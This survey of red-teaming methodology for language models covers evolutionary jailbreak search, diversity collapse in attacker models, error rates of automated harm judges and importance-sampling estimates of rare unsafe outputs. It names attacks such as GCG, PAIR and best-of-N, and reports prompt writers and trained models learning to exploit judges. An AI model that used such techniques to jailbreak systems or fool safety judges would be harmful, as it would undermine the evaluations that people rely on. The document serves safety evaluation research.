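*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, November 2026) tests how the choice of diversity measure and grouping method affects the search. This time, Shelar and Desell calculated distance from the prompts alone, without the responses.

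One measure was embedding distance. The other used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Two prompts counted as similar if the model gave a high probability that each implied the other.

The two grouping methods were the leader-based procedure described above and incremental DBSCAN, which links prompts that lie close together and treats a chain of links as one species. Suppose the distance limit is 0.10, prompts X and Y are 0.08 apart, Y and Z are 0.08 apart, and X and Z are 0.15 apart. DBSCAN puts all three in one species because Y connects them, whereas the leader-based method leaves Z out if X is the leader.

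Shelar and Desell first applied the four combinations to 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. They traced each prompt to the starting prompt it descended from, checked its topic with a separate embedding model, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand. They counted a prompt as off-topic if its topic did not match that of its species.

| Measure and grouping | Species | Largest species, share of grouped prompts | Off-topic |
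|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leaders | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding, DBSCAN | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Implication, leaders | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Implication, DBSCAN | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

The implication measure sometimes linked prompts on different topics. In leader clustering, a bad link usually misplaces one prompt, but in DBSCAN it can merge two whole groups. The difference remained when Shelar and Desell adjusted the thresholds so that both measures linked about the same share of pairs.

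The number of species also depended heavily on the limit. With embeddings and DBSCAN, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the number of species from 167 to 20, and the largest contained 96% of the grouped prompts. At 0.30, there was only one species. A species count therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the limit and the size of the largest species.

Shelar and Desell then ran the full search ten times with each combination, and ten times without species. Every run started from the same 50 prompts and tested 2,000. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the prompts and responded to them, and OpenAI's moderation service scored the responses for illicit content. The main result was the mean score of a run's 50 best prompts:

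| Measure and grouping | Median score of the top 50 | Median number of species | Largest species, share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leaders | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Implication, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Implication, DBSCAN | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| No species | 0.60 | – | – |

The ranking is uncertain because scores varied a lot between runs. Shelar and Desell resampled the ten runs 10,000 times to estimate the advantage of DBSCAN over leaders. The estimate was 0.050 with embeddings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with the implication measure (−0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero. The two methods also differ in more than grouping, since the leader-based version limits the size of each species and retires surplus prompts, while DBSCAN keeps every prompt as a possible parent.

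The top 50 prompts became more alike over the run in every configuration, and neither grouping method reliably slowed this. Having more species did not help either. The configuration with 89 species typically had only two whose best prompt scored at least 0.8.

The two configurations that scored 0.80 had very different populations. With embeddings and DBSCAN, 21 species had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. A typical run had only three species that reached 0.8, so these 21 presumably come from several runs, and a single run would cover fewer topics. With the implication measure and DBSCAN, 70 prompts outside any species scored above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with the same starting prompt. An evaluator who saw only the top score would rate the two searches equally. Counting the species would have warned the evaluator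 here, but the leader-based runs had many species and few of them contained a strong prompt.

### Recognizing a collapse

Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, population structure, diversity of meaning and topic coverage together. An evaluator also needs a baseline to tell whether a mean distance of 0.14 is high or low.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared a trained prompt-writing model with its untrained version. The model earned a reward only for success against a second model, which learned to resist it. Before training, Tava defined collapse as meeting two conditions. Prompts for the same request had to lose at least a quarter of their original spread, with the whole 95% interval beyond that threshold, and success on the first attempt had to rise by at least ten percentage points. The second condition excludes a model that has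 broken down and writes the same useless prompt every time.

All three runs met the definition after twelve rounds. The prompts had lost 37% to 39% of their spread, while success on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The stated intervals are somewhat optimistic, because the decision to stop came after the diversity had already fallen below the threshold. Tava's other measurements show why one number isn't enough:

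- **Timing:** In two runs the prompts first became more varied, by as much as 66%, so an early check would have been reassuring.
- **Length:** In two runs the prompts roughly doubled in length, and longer prompts had more similar embeddings even before training. Among prompts of similar length the loss was only 28% to 32%, and the intervals no longer excluded a loss of less than a quarter.
- **Near-duplicates:** The share of near-identical pairs rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. Most pairs were still not near-duplicates, so a filter for copies would have missed much of the narrowing.
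- **Strategy:** Two runs lost almost the same amount of spread, but one ended with 79% of its successes from a single strategy, while the other spread them over four.

These are the signs to look for, with other possible causes that an evaluator should rule out:

| What to report | Sign of collapse | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts in the largest species | Rises towards 100% | The limit is too loose, or chains join unrelated prompts |
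| Effective number of topics and strategies | Falls while the number of occupied categories stays the same | Too few successes to estimate the shares |
| Mean distance among the best prompts, compared with the start | Falls while success rises | The prompts have become longer |
| Share of near-duplicates | Rises | The prompts share a long fixed passage |
| Starting prompts that still have high-scoring descendants | Only a few remain | The other starting prompts could not lead to a failure |
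| Kinds of unsafe response | Stay the same while the prompts keep changing | The judge recognizes only one kind of harm |

All of these figures should include prompts that belong to no species, since the strongest prompts may be among them. A person should also read a sample of the best prompts from each species, because automatic labels can miss a shared trick that is obvious to a reader.

### Starting from varied prompts

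A search that starts from similar prompts may never reach some kinds of failure. Language models tend to produce similar prompts when an evaluator asks for them one at a time, because the model doesn't have its earlier prompts in context and so can't avoid repeating them.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy in a search for ordinary instructions that lead computer-use agents to cause harm nobody asked for. These agents operate a computer on a user's behalf, and one told to clean up after a task may, for example, delete the user's original files. A language model writes the first versions of the instructions, and the search then refines them.

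Jones and colleagues asked four models for 5 to 50 starting instructions per task, either one at a time or several at once with a probability for each. These are the averages:

| Measure | One at a time | Several at once |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Edit distance (higher means more varied) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Entropy of strategies (higher means more varied) | 0.93 | 1.36 |

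Asking for several starting instructions at once made the wording more varied for all four models, but it did not always make the strategies more varied. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the entropy of strategies rose from 0.88 to 1.84, while for GPT-5 it stayed almost the same, at 1.03 and 1.00. An evaluator who checked only the wording would have missed this difference. The comparison measured only how varied the starting instructions were, so it does not show how many additional failures the variety helps to find.

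## Checking that the outputs found are really unsafe

A search ends with a list of responses that the judge labelled unsafe, and some of those labels are wrong. If an evaluator draws one response per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses raises the measured success rate by at most half a percentage point. In a large search with the same judge, most of the responses reported as unsafe can be safe.

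### How small errors add up

If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, the chance that the judge flags at least one of N responses to a prompt that never leads to an unsafe response is 1 − 0.995^N. This chance is 27% for 64 responses and 99% for 1,024, so a search that samples 1,024 responses per prompt would count almost every such prompt as a failure.

Some judges make more errors than this. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people label 600 attempts to get harmful answers from four models. The automated judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses overall, and 7.6% of those about chemical threats. At an error rate of 2.3%, a harmless prompt has a 77% chance of at least one false alarm in 64 sampled responses.

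The share of flagged responses that are really unsafe is the judge's precision, and it depends on how rare unsafe responses are. *Agentic Security* (2026) derives it from Bayes' rule:

precision = πη / [πη + (1 − π)φ]

Here π is the share of all responses that are unsafe, η the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and φ the share of safe responses that it flags. Suppose η is 90% and φ is 0.5%. The precision is 95% if a tenth of the responses are unsafe, but only 15% if one in a thousand is. A judge can therefore do well in a validation test with many unsafe examples and still be wrong about most of the responses it flags when unsafe ones are rare. The same paper estimates that simple pattern matching flags about 30% of safe responses from modern models. Its researchers' own testing software had reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

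These errors aren't independent, because some prompts are more likely to cause them than others. An average error rate of 0.5% could come from a 10% rate on one prompt in twenty and none on the rest. Then at most 5% of prompts would be wrongly flagged, however many responses the evaluator drew. But with enough responses, each of those prompts would produce dozens of false alarms, making them look like the most convincing finds.

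### Errors that selection favours

Selecting on the judge's score can change the judge's error rate, unlike drawing more responses. The first version of Rainbow Teaming used a classifier's probability of "unsafe" as its fitness score. Mikayel Samvelyan recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that some mutated prompts were so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target model. The classifier began to flag safe responses, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't elicit unsafe ones.

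Samvelyan and colleagues later tested using only the score of one classifier, Llama Guard, to decide which prompts entered the archive. Compared with their usual method, in which a judge compares two responses, this gave a higher success rate according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4. The archive also nearly stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum.

Comparing responses doesn't always make a judge more reliable, though. In a preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained to solve problems learned to exploit a judge more quickly when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. When comparing, the judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness.

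A judge trained on the target model's own output may be harder to fool. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a prompt writer to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. When they rewarded it using a classifier built from an existing collection of true and false claims, it learned to write toxic nonsense that the classifier scored as false. They then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true, false or neither, and trained a new classifier on those labels. With the new classifier, the prompts were about American politics, and the responses touched on subjects that attract misinformation. The third label helped because nonsense no longer had to be labeled true or false.

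The judge's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. *AI Finds A Way* also describes ACES, a system that fills a MAP-Elites archive with programming puzzles. In one test, the model that wrote the puzzles added comments listing skills that the code didn't require. A second model, which sorted the puzzles by skill, copied the lists, so the archive looked varied when it wasn't. The developers fixed this by showing the sorting model only the code. By the same reasoning, a red-teaming judge should probably see the original request and the response, but not the evolved prompt.

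An evaluator can adapt a rule from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) to tell exploitation from ordinary error. The paper studies training in which the judge's verdict is a model's only reward. It measures how often the judge accepts each kind of wrong answer, and counts a kind as exploited only if that rate is at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive checks. In a search, the evaluator can label flagged responses from the early and late rounds and compare the number of false alarms per thousand responses drawn. A steady rate suggests that ordinary errors are accumulating as more responses are drawn, while a rising rate suggests that selection is favoring responses that exploit a weakness in the judge.

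The same experiments included a judge built to accept any answer in the wrong format. One model learned to exploit it after about 300 accepted samples, but another, which produced such answers only five times in 76,800 samples, never did. A search that seeks variety will probably find more of a judge's weaknesses because it produces more unusual text.

### Retesting the winners

Even with a perfect judge, a search that tries each prompt once will overestimate how often the prompts it keeps lead to unsafe responses. Suppose it tests 1,000 prompts, of which ten lead to an unsafe response half the time and the other 990 do so 1% of the time. About five prompts from the first group and ten from the second will produce an unsafe response on their single trial. The observed success rate of these fifteen prompts is 100%, but their true rate averages about 17%.

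The remedy is to draw fresh responses to the prompts the search kept and exclude the original successes from the count. With 20 new responses each, the good prompts should succeed about ten times and the poor ones hardly ever. This takes only 300 responses, though it can't recover the five good prompts that failed the first trial. Angell and colleagues made a similar check after estimating the risk of 25 rewordings of each request. They sampled again from the rewordings with the highest estimates and found that these did produce harmful output in fewer draws.

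A response search needs a different check, which is to read each response labeled harmful a second time. PDPS returns genuine samples from the target model, so only the judge's label is in question. A safe response on the next draw doesn't show that the earlier one was harmless, though repeated draws do show how often the prompt leads to a harmful response.

To claim that a method works on new requests, the evaluator also needs to use new requests in the retest. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over the software that surrounds a coding agent. One variant scored 100% for both function and security on the 30 tasks used in the search, up from 46.7% for the original, but tests on other tasks showed that the security did not carry over. The scores came from running the code rather than from a judge, so changing judges would not have prevented this error.

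### A human audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B), using 100 requests from HarmBench. The attacks were repeated sampling of the unmodified request, GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve the prompt, and best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt's characters, up to 10,000 times. The StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked in practice.

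By this standard, 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful. The paper reverses the percentages and reports 78% as harmful. That contradicts its statement that each level of the scale has fewer responses than the level below it, which would limit the top three of the five levels to at most 60% of the responses.

The researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both), compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses to the judge-guided version of GCG, a judge called JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one only 48% of the time.

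The judges' chance-level accuracy applies to difficult cases, which are the kind a search returns, and not to everything a model writes. All the harmless responses in the test were ones that StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated as harmful, and the test left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognize.

The audit also didn't measure how often StrongREJECT missed harmful responses. The researchers didn't label the responses it had rated safe, because nearly all of them would have been refusals. The judge for the *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of harmful responses, so such errors can be common. A model whose harmful responses are hard to recognize could look safer than it is.

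The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it, because it tries thousands of variants and the judge can wrongly count any of them as a success.

### Why another correction hardly changed the results

Beyer and colleagues, whose budget experiments favoured drawing many responses, checked whether false alarms explained their gains. They also used StrongREJECT. Two people labelled 400 flagged responses, and the judge's precision was 59% for single greedy responses. For runs in which the judge had flagged only one of many responses, where a mistake matters most, it was 54%. These are the success rates for GCG before and after the correction:

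| Model | One response, as judged | Corrected | 50 responses, as judged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 20% | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 2% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover | 6% | 5% | 37% | 35% |

Beyer and colleagues write that they multiplied the single-response rates by the precision of 59%, but the rates they report are only about a fifth lower than the unadjusted rates. Multiplying by 59% would give 15% for Gemma and 19% for Llama 3.1, which would make the advantage of 50 responses over one even larger.

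The two studies reached such different conclusions partly because they corrected for the judge's errors in different ways. The audit multiplied the success rate by the judge's precision, which is right if each prompt has one flagged response, as when a search stops at its first apparent success. Beyer and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of a prompt's flagged responses was truly harmful. Suppose the judge flags something for 80 of 100 prompts and has a precision of 22%. The audit's correction leaves about 18 successful prompts. If each of those 80 prompts has ten flagged responses and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one response is truly harmful is 1 − 0.78^10, or 92%, and Beyer and colleagues' correction leaves about 73.

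The second correction counts too many successes if false alarms cluster on the same prompts. In the extreme case, either all ten flagged responses to a prompt are harmful or none are, and the number of successes falls back to 18. Beyer and colleagues call their corrected rates a conservative lower bound because the rates leave out harmful responses that the judges missed, but the bound holds only if errors on the same prompt are close to independent. The audit found that the judges' accuracy varied considerably between requests, so some clustering is likely. Labelling several flagged responses to the same prompt would show how much clustering there is.

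The judge's precision also differed, at 22% in the audit and 54% to 59% in the comparison above. The audit included best-of-N, which Beyer and colleagues left out of that comparison, and used different target models. A stricter definition of harm doesn't seem to explain the lower precision, since the audit counted partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. Because a single judge's precision can vary this much, an evaluator can't rely on a figure from someone else's study.

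### Whether to let a judge steer the search

BOA uses a judge in its selection step, while PDPS does not. Such a judge steers the search towards likely failures but away from harms that it misses. The *AI Security Leaderboard*'s judge missed 33% of the harmful responses about biology but only 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. A search steered by that judge would favour cyberattacks even if the target model was equally weak in both areas, so the final list would make the model look safer on biology than on cyberattacks.

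Some evidence suggests that steering a search with a judge inflates success rates only slightly. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the 2023 experiment on decoding settings, choosing the most promising response with a separate scoring model gave a success rate only modestly lower than choosing it with the final judge. However, the scoring model was trained by the same method as the judge and on similar data, so it probably shared many of the judge's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues ran the judge-guided version of GCG with two different judges inside the search, one of which was also their final judge, and got similar results. Exploitation of the judge is therefore a risk to check for, but it does not happen in every search.

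A reasonable compromise is to steer the search with one judge and check the outputs with another that was not used in the search. The evaluator can also reserve some places in the population for candidates that score low with the steering judge but differ from the rest. People can then read a sample of these, which gives unfamiliar kinds of harm some chance of reaching the final list.

### A checking procedure

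1. Draw a random sample of flagged responses for each target model and each search method, and label them by hand. The people labelling should see the original request and the response, but not the judge's score. If 60 of 100 are truly unsafe, the precision is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%.
2. Label a sample of the responses that the judge passed as safe. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), researchers checked equal numbers of judged successes and failures, and every error they found was a false alarm. But finding no missed harm in 100 responses still allows a rate of up to 3%, which could mean thousands of missed harms in a large search.
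3. Retest the best prompts with fresh responses, and require several flagged ones before counting a prompt as a failure.
4. Run a second judge on everything that the first one flagged, and check its errors against the human labels too.
5. Report the original rate next to the corrected one, with the method of correction and the number of human labels.

The number of flagged responses to require depends on how many the evaluator draws. For a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, with independent errors, this is the chance that a harmless prompt still counts as a failure:

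| Flagged responses required | 64 draws | 1,024 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 99% |
| 2 | 4% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 89% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 4% |

This rule discards very rare failures, which the search is meant to find. A prompt with a query risk of 0.001 produces about one unsafe response in 1,024 draws, so a threshold of ten would reject the prompt. A person has to read such isolated responses, which is feasible if the second judge has first removed most of the false alarms.

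A second judge can be accurate. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with a person on 93% of 200 responses, with ten false alarms and four misses. But two judges may make the same mistake. In the *Coin Flip* audit, when three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. One accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% of the time on a set of general questions. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote did not reliably prevent such errors.

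The human labels used to test a judge must also differ from those used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 80% of the small set used to adjust its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

With labels for both flagged and unflagged responses, the evaluator can correct for both kinds of error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for judges of correctness, and it applies equally to judges of harm:

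true rate = (flagged rate − φ) / (η − φ)

The rates here are shares of individual responses, not of prompts. The judge in the *AI Security Leaderboard* flags 2.3% of safe responses (φ) and 76.4% of unsafe ones (η). If it flags 5% of all responses, the corrected rate of unsafe responses is 3.6%, but if it flags 25%, the corrected rate is 31%. The uncorrected rate is too high when unsafe responses are rare but too low when they are common, so correcting only for false alarms would lower the 25% figure when it should be raised.

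The result is only as reliable as the estimates of φ and η, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an interval that includes the uncertainty in both. This matters most for rare harms. If a judge wrongly flags one of 200 safe responses, φ could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. If the judge then flags 1% of responses, all of those flags might be errors. Only more human labels can narrow the range for φ, so running the judge on another million responses would not help.

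## Estimating how often one prompt leads to an unsafe output

Suppose PDPS returns 16 responses to a prompt and people confirm that four are unsafe. The selection steps favour responses that differ from refusals, which raises the share of unsafe ones by an unknown factor, so this 25% is not an estimate of the query risk.

The factor by which selection overstates the risk also varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose three prompts have query risks of 0.2%, 2% and 20%, so that 2, 20 and 200 of 1,000 openings lead to unsafe responses. If the refusals form one tight group and the unsafe openings another, the mean distance among ten survivors is greatest when five come from each group. Selection would then keep 2, 5 and 5 unsafe openings, or 20%, 50% and 50% of the survivors. These shares are 100, 25 and 2.5 times the query risks.

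An evaluator could recover the rate if the search had chosen candidates at random and recorded each one's chance of being kept. Suppose that, for the first prompt, the search always keeps both unsafe openings and picks 8 of the 998 refusals at random. Each kept refusal then counts as about 125 refusals and each unsafe opening counts as one, so the weighted share of unsafe openings is 2 in 1,000, which is correct. PDPS provides no such weights because its greedy rule selects candidates from a given pool without any randomness.

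### Importance sampling

Plain sampling requires many draws, though no weights. If the query risk is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 draws contains 0.05 unsafe responses on average. About 95% of such samples contain none, so the estimate is zero. In the rest, the estimate is at least 1 in 500, which is twenty times the true risk.

Importance sampling draws the responses from a different model, the proposal model, which gives unsafe responses more often, and then corrects for the difference. Write P(x) for the probability that the target model gives response x, and Q(x) for the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if not. The query risk is the total probability of all harmful responses:

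p = Σ P(x) h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the proposal model, in which each harmful response counts by its weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). With k draws, the estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is exactly p.

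Suppose the proposal model gives harmful responses 20% of the time and has raised the probability of each one by the same factor. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 draws are harmful, and 100 × 0.0005/500 recovers the true rate of 0.0001. The number of harmful draws varies by about 9 from run to run, so the estimate is typically off by 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws to be as accurate.

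The method's one strict requirement is the support condition, which means the proposal model must be able to give every response the target model can give. For estimating p, only the harmful responses need to meet this condition. Truncation can break it. If the proposal model samples with a tight top-p and the target model doesn't, some harmful responses may have a Q of zero, and drawing more samples won't account for them.

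### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

A proposal model can satisfy the support condition and still produce a misleading estimate. Suppose the target model gives two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal model gives the first kind in 20% of draws but the second in only one of every 100,000. Each response of the first kind then has a weight of 0.00025, and each of the second kind has a weight of 5.

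In 99.5% of runs with 500 draws, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a single response of that kind adds 5/500 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct, but an evaluator who repeated the run five times would probably get five similar estimates, all too low.

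A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², computed here over the harmful responses. It is 100 for 100 responses with equal weights, but falls to about 4 if one of them weighs 99 times as much as each of the others. However, it includes only the weights of responses that were sampled, so it would still be high in the 99.5% of runs that miss the second kind.

Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the proposal model does, the weight is about 17,000.

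### Building and tuning the proposal model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model from the target model. They compare the target model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and use the difference to make the model refuse less during generation. To keep the importance weights from becoming too extreme, they can also mix the altered model's probabilities with the target model's at each token, and let the target model generate the rest of the response after a set number of tokens.

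The handover suits a model whose first few words decide whether it refuses, as Qi and colleagues found. Once the target model takes over, P and Q give every token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. With an even mixture, the proposal model gives any token at least half the probability that the target model gives it, so each token can at most double the weight. If the handover comes after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024.

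That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the alteration, the share of the mixture and the point of handover. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses, but they resemble the target model's own less. The ideal proposal model would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would reveal the answer. Nobody can sample from this ideal directly, so Angell and colleagues look for the settings that come closest to it. They generate responses under randomly chosen settings and pick the settings s that minimize

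−(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) log Q_s(xᵢ)

They choose the proposal model that assigns the highest probability to the harmful responses they found, giving more weight to responses that the target model is more likely to produce. To test other settings, they only need to recompute the probabilities of the existing samples. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used the resulting proposal model for all of them.

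They compared 1,000 draws from the proposal model with their 10,000 plain draws per request, and the two estimates roughly agreed for most requests on all five models. With 500 draws, the method detected a risk on more requests than plain sampling did with 1,000. They also tested it on 20 leading but harmless questions for each of two faults, flattering agreement and made-up facts. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. Overall, they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that it can estimate risks around 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. This reduction is far smaller than the 2,500-fold reduction in the idealized example, where all the weights were equal. It also counts only the draws used for the estimate and excludes tuning.

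The comparison can confirm little about risks below 10⁻³. A request with a risk of 10⁻⁴ produces one harmful response in 10,000 plain draws on average, and a count of one is compatible with any risk from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain draws produced no harmful response. This was unavoidable because a logarithmic scale can't show zero, but it favours requests whose plain estimate happened to be high. If the true risk is 10⁻⁵, plain sampling finds a harmful response only about a tenth of the time, and its estimate is then at least ten times too high.

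One of their published estimates, for a request to Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by plain sampling. An estimate this small may be right, or the proposal model may have missed the kind of harmful response that the target model is most likely to give. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is zero. Zero harmful responses in N plain draws would put an upper bound of about 3/N on the query risk, but zero in N draws from a proposal model bounds only how often the proposal model gives harmful responses.

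### What the method needs and leaves out

Altering the target model requires its weights, so outsiders can't apply the method to a closed model. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal models might require only the ability to start the target model's response for it and read its token probabilities.

The judge's errors distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. Suppose the target model nearly always refuses and the proposal model refuses half the time. A refusal then has an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 500 draws, that adds about 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. People should therefore read the flagged responses with the largest weights first, because a few of them may account for most of the estimate.

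Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single requests to models that answer without extended reasoning. In principle, it could also work for reasoning models, if the weight covers both the reasoning and the answer, and for conversations, if a second model plays the user. Both extensions add many tokens before the output is judged, which would probably make the weights more uneven.

### Correcting during generation

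Importance sampling weighs a response once it is complete. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, brought to language models a method that applies the correction as the text grows. It holds K partial responses and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial response by one token, sampled from the target model or a proposal model.
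2. Weight each one by how much its prospects have changed. The prospects come from a twist function, ψ, which estimates the chance that a partial response will end in the event of interest.
3. Draw K partial responses at random from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising ones multiply and most of the others disappear.

The weight at step t is

wₜ = [P(token)/Q(token)] × ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁

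At the last step, the verdict on the finished response replaces ψₜ. The estimate of p is the product of the average weights at all the steps.

Suppose we sample 1,000 openings from the target model, so that the ratio P/Q is always 1, and treat the rest of each response as one further step. The twist function estimates that two of the openings each have a 0.5 chance of ending in a harmful response, and that the other 998, all refusals, each have a 0.001 chance. The average weight is about 0.002. After resampling, about half of the 1,000 openings are copies of the two promising ones and half are refusals. If half of the promising copies lead to harmful responses and none of the refusals do, there are 250 harmful responses. Each has a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, so the average weight for this step is 0.5 across all 1,000 responses. The estimated probability of a harmful response is the product of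 the two averages, 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.001.

This is correct because two openings in a thousand each had a 50% chance of leading to an unsafe output. The twist function had scored the refusals too high, and the second step corrected for that. The estimate is unbiased as long as the twist function never rules out an opening that could lead to an unsafe output, but a poor twist function makes single runs unreliable.

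Zhao and colleagues train the twist function to distinguish beginnings that lead to the event from those the model typically writes. They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Drawing tokens from the target model and using the twist function only for resampling gave accurate estimates once the population was large enough. Using the twist function to choose tokens too gave accurate estimates with a population orders of magnitude smaller, and resampling then made no difference.

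They also provide a check against estimates that agree with each other but are all too low. The logarithm of the estimate from ordinary runs is on average too low. If one of the K places instead holds a random draw from the target model's harmful responses, which the program never discards, the logarithm is on average too high. When the two averages are close, the estimate is sound. A response found by PDPS can't be used for this, because selection favours unusual ones. Getting a random one by plain sampling takes 10,000 draws on average at a risk of 10⁻⁴.

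### An extend-and-prune search that keeps its weights

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo looks much like PDPS, since both extend a population of partial responses and drop most of the unpromising ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method that is even closer to PDPS. The target model writes every token, and at intervals the program sorts the partial responses into groups by their hidden states. Each group then gets about the same number of places in the population, however many members it had. Sorting worked most reliably when the hidden states were summarized by their average over the last layer, which Hajra and colleagues also use to measure distance.

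The program fills each group's places by drawing from its members at random, then divides the group's total weight equally among the copies drawn. With 1,000 openings, each starts with a weight of 0.001. The two promising ones form a group with a total weight of 0.002, and the 998 refusals form another with 0.998. If each group gets 500 places, every copy in the first has a weight of 0.000004. If half of those copies turn out harmful, their weights add up to 0.001, which is again the right answer.

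| | PDPS | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tokens | Target model | Target or proposal model | Target model |
| Basis for selection | Distance from the others, and token probability | Estimated chance of a harmful ending | Membership of a group |
| How selection works | Greedy choice | Random draws in proportion to weight | Random draws within each group |
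| Copies of one candidate | One | Any number | Any number |
| Size of the population | Shrinks | Constant | Constant |
| Record of the selection | None | Average weight at every step | Weight of every partial response |
| Result | A few varied responses | An estimate of p | An estimate of p |

Copying reduces variety because hundreds of finished responses can share one opening. PDPS would have kept only one copy of that opening.

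Weighted Ensemble gives unbiased estimates however the program forms the groups, but the grouping affects how useful a single run is. When Liu and colleagues used random groups on the toxic-story task, only 0.1% of the finished stories were toxic. When they grouped by hidden states at first and later by the judge's score, the best versions produced between 54% and 77% toxic stories. Grouping by the judge's score from the start produced even more toxic stories but less accurate estimates. The first few words give a judge little evidence, which is also a reason for caution about using one to prune openings in a search.

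### How the three estimators compare

For one story prompt, about a million ordinary samples produced 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues gave each method 14,336 samples per run and averaged the estimates from 40 runs. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble came within 5% of that rate, twisted sequential Monte Carlo within 11%, and the method of Angell and colleagues within 35%.

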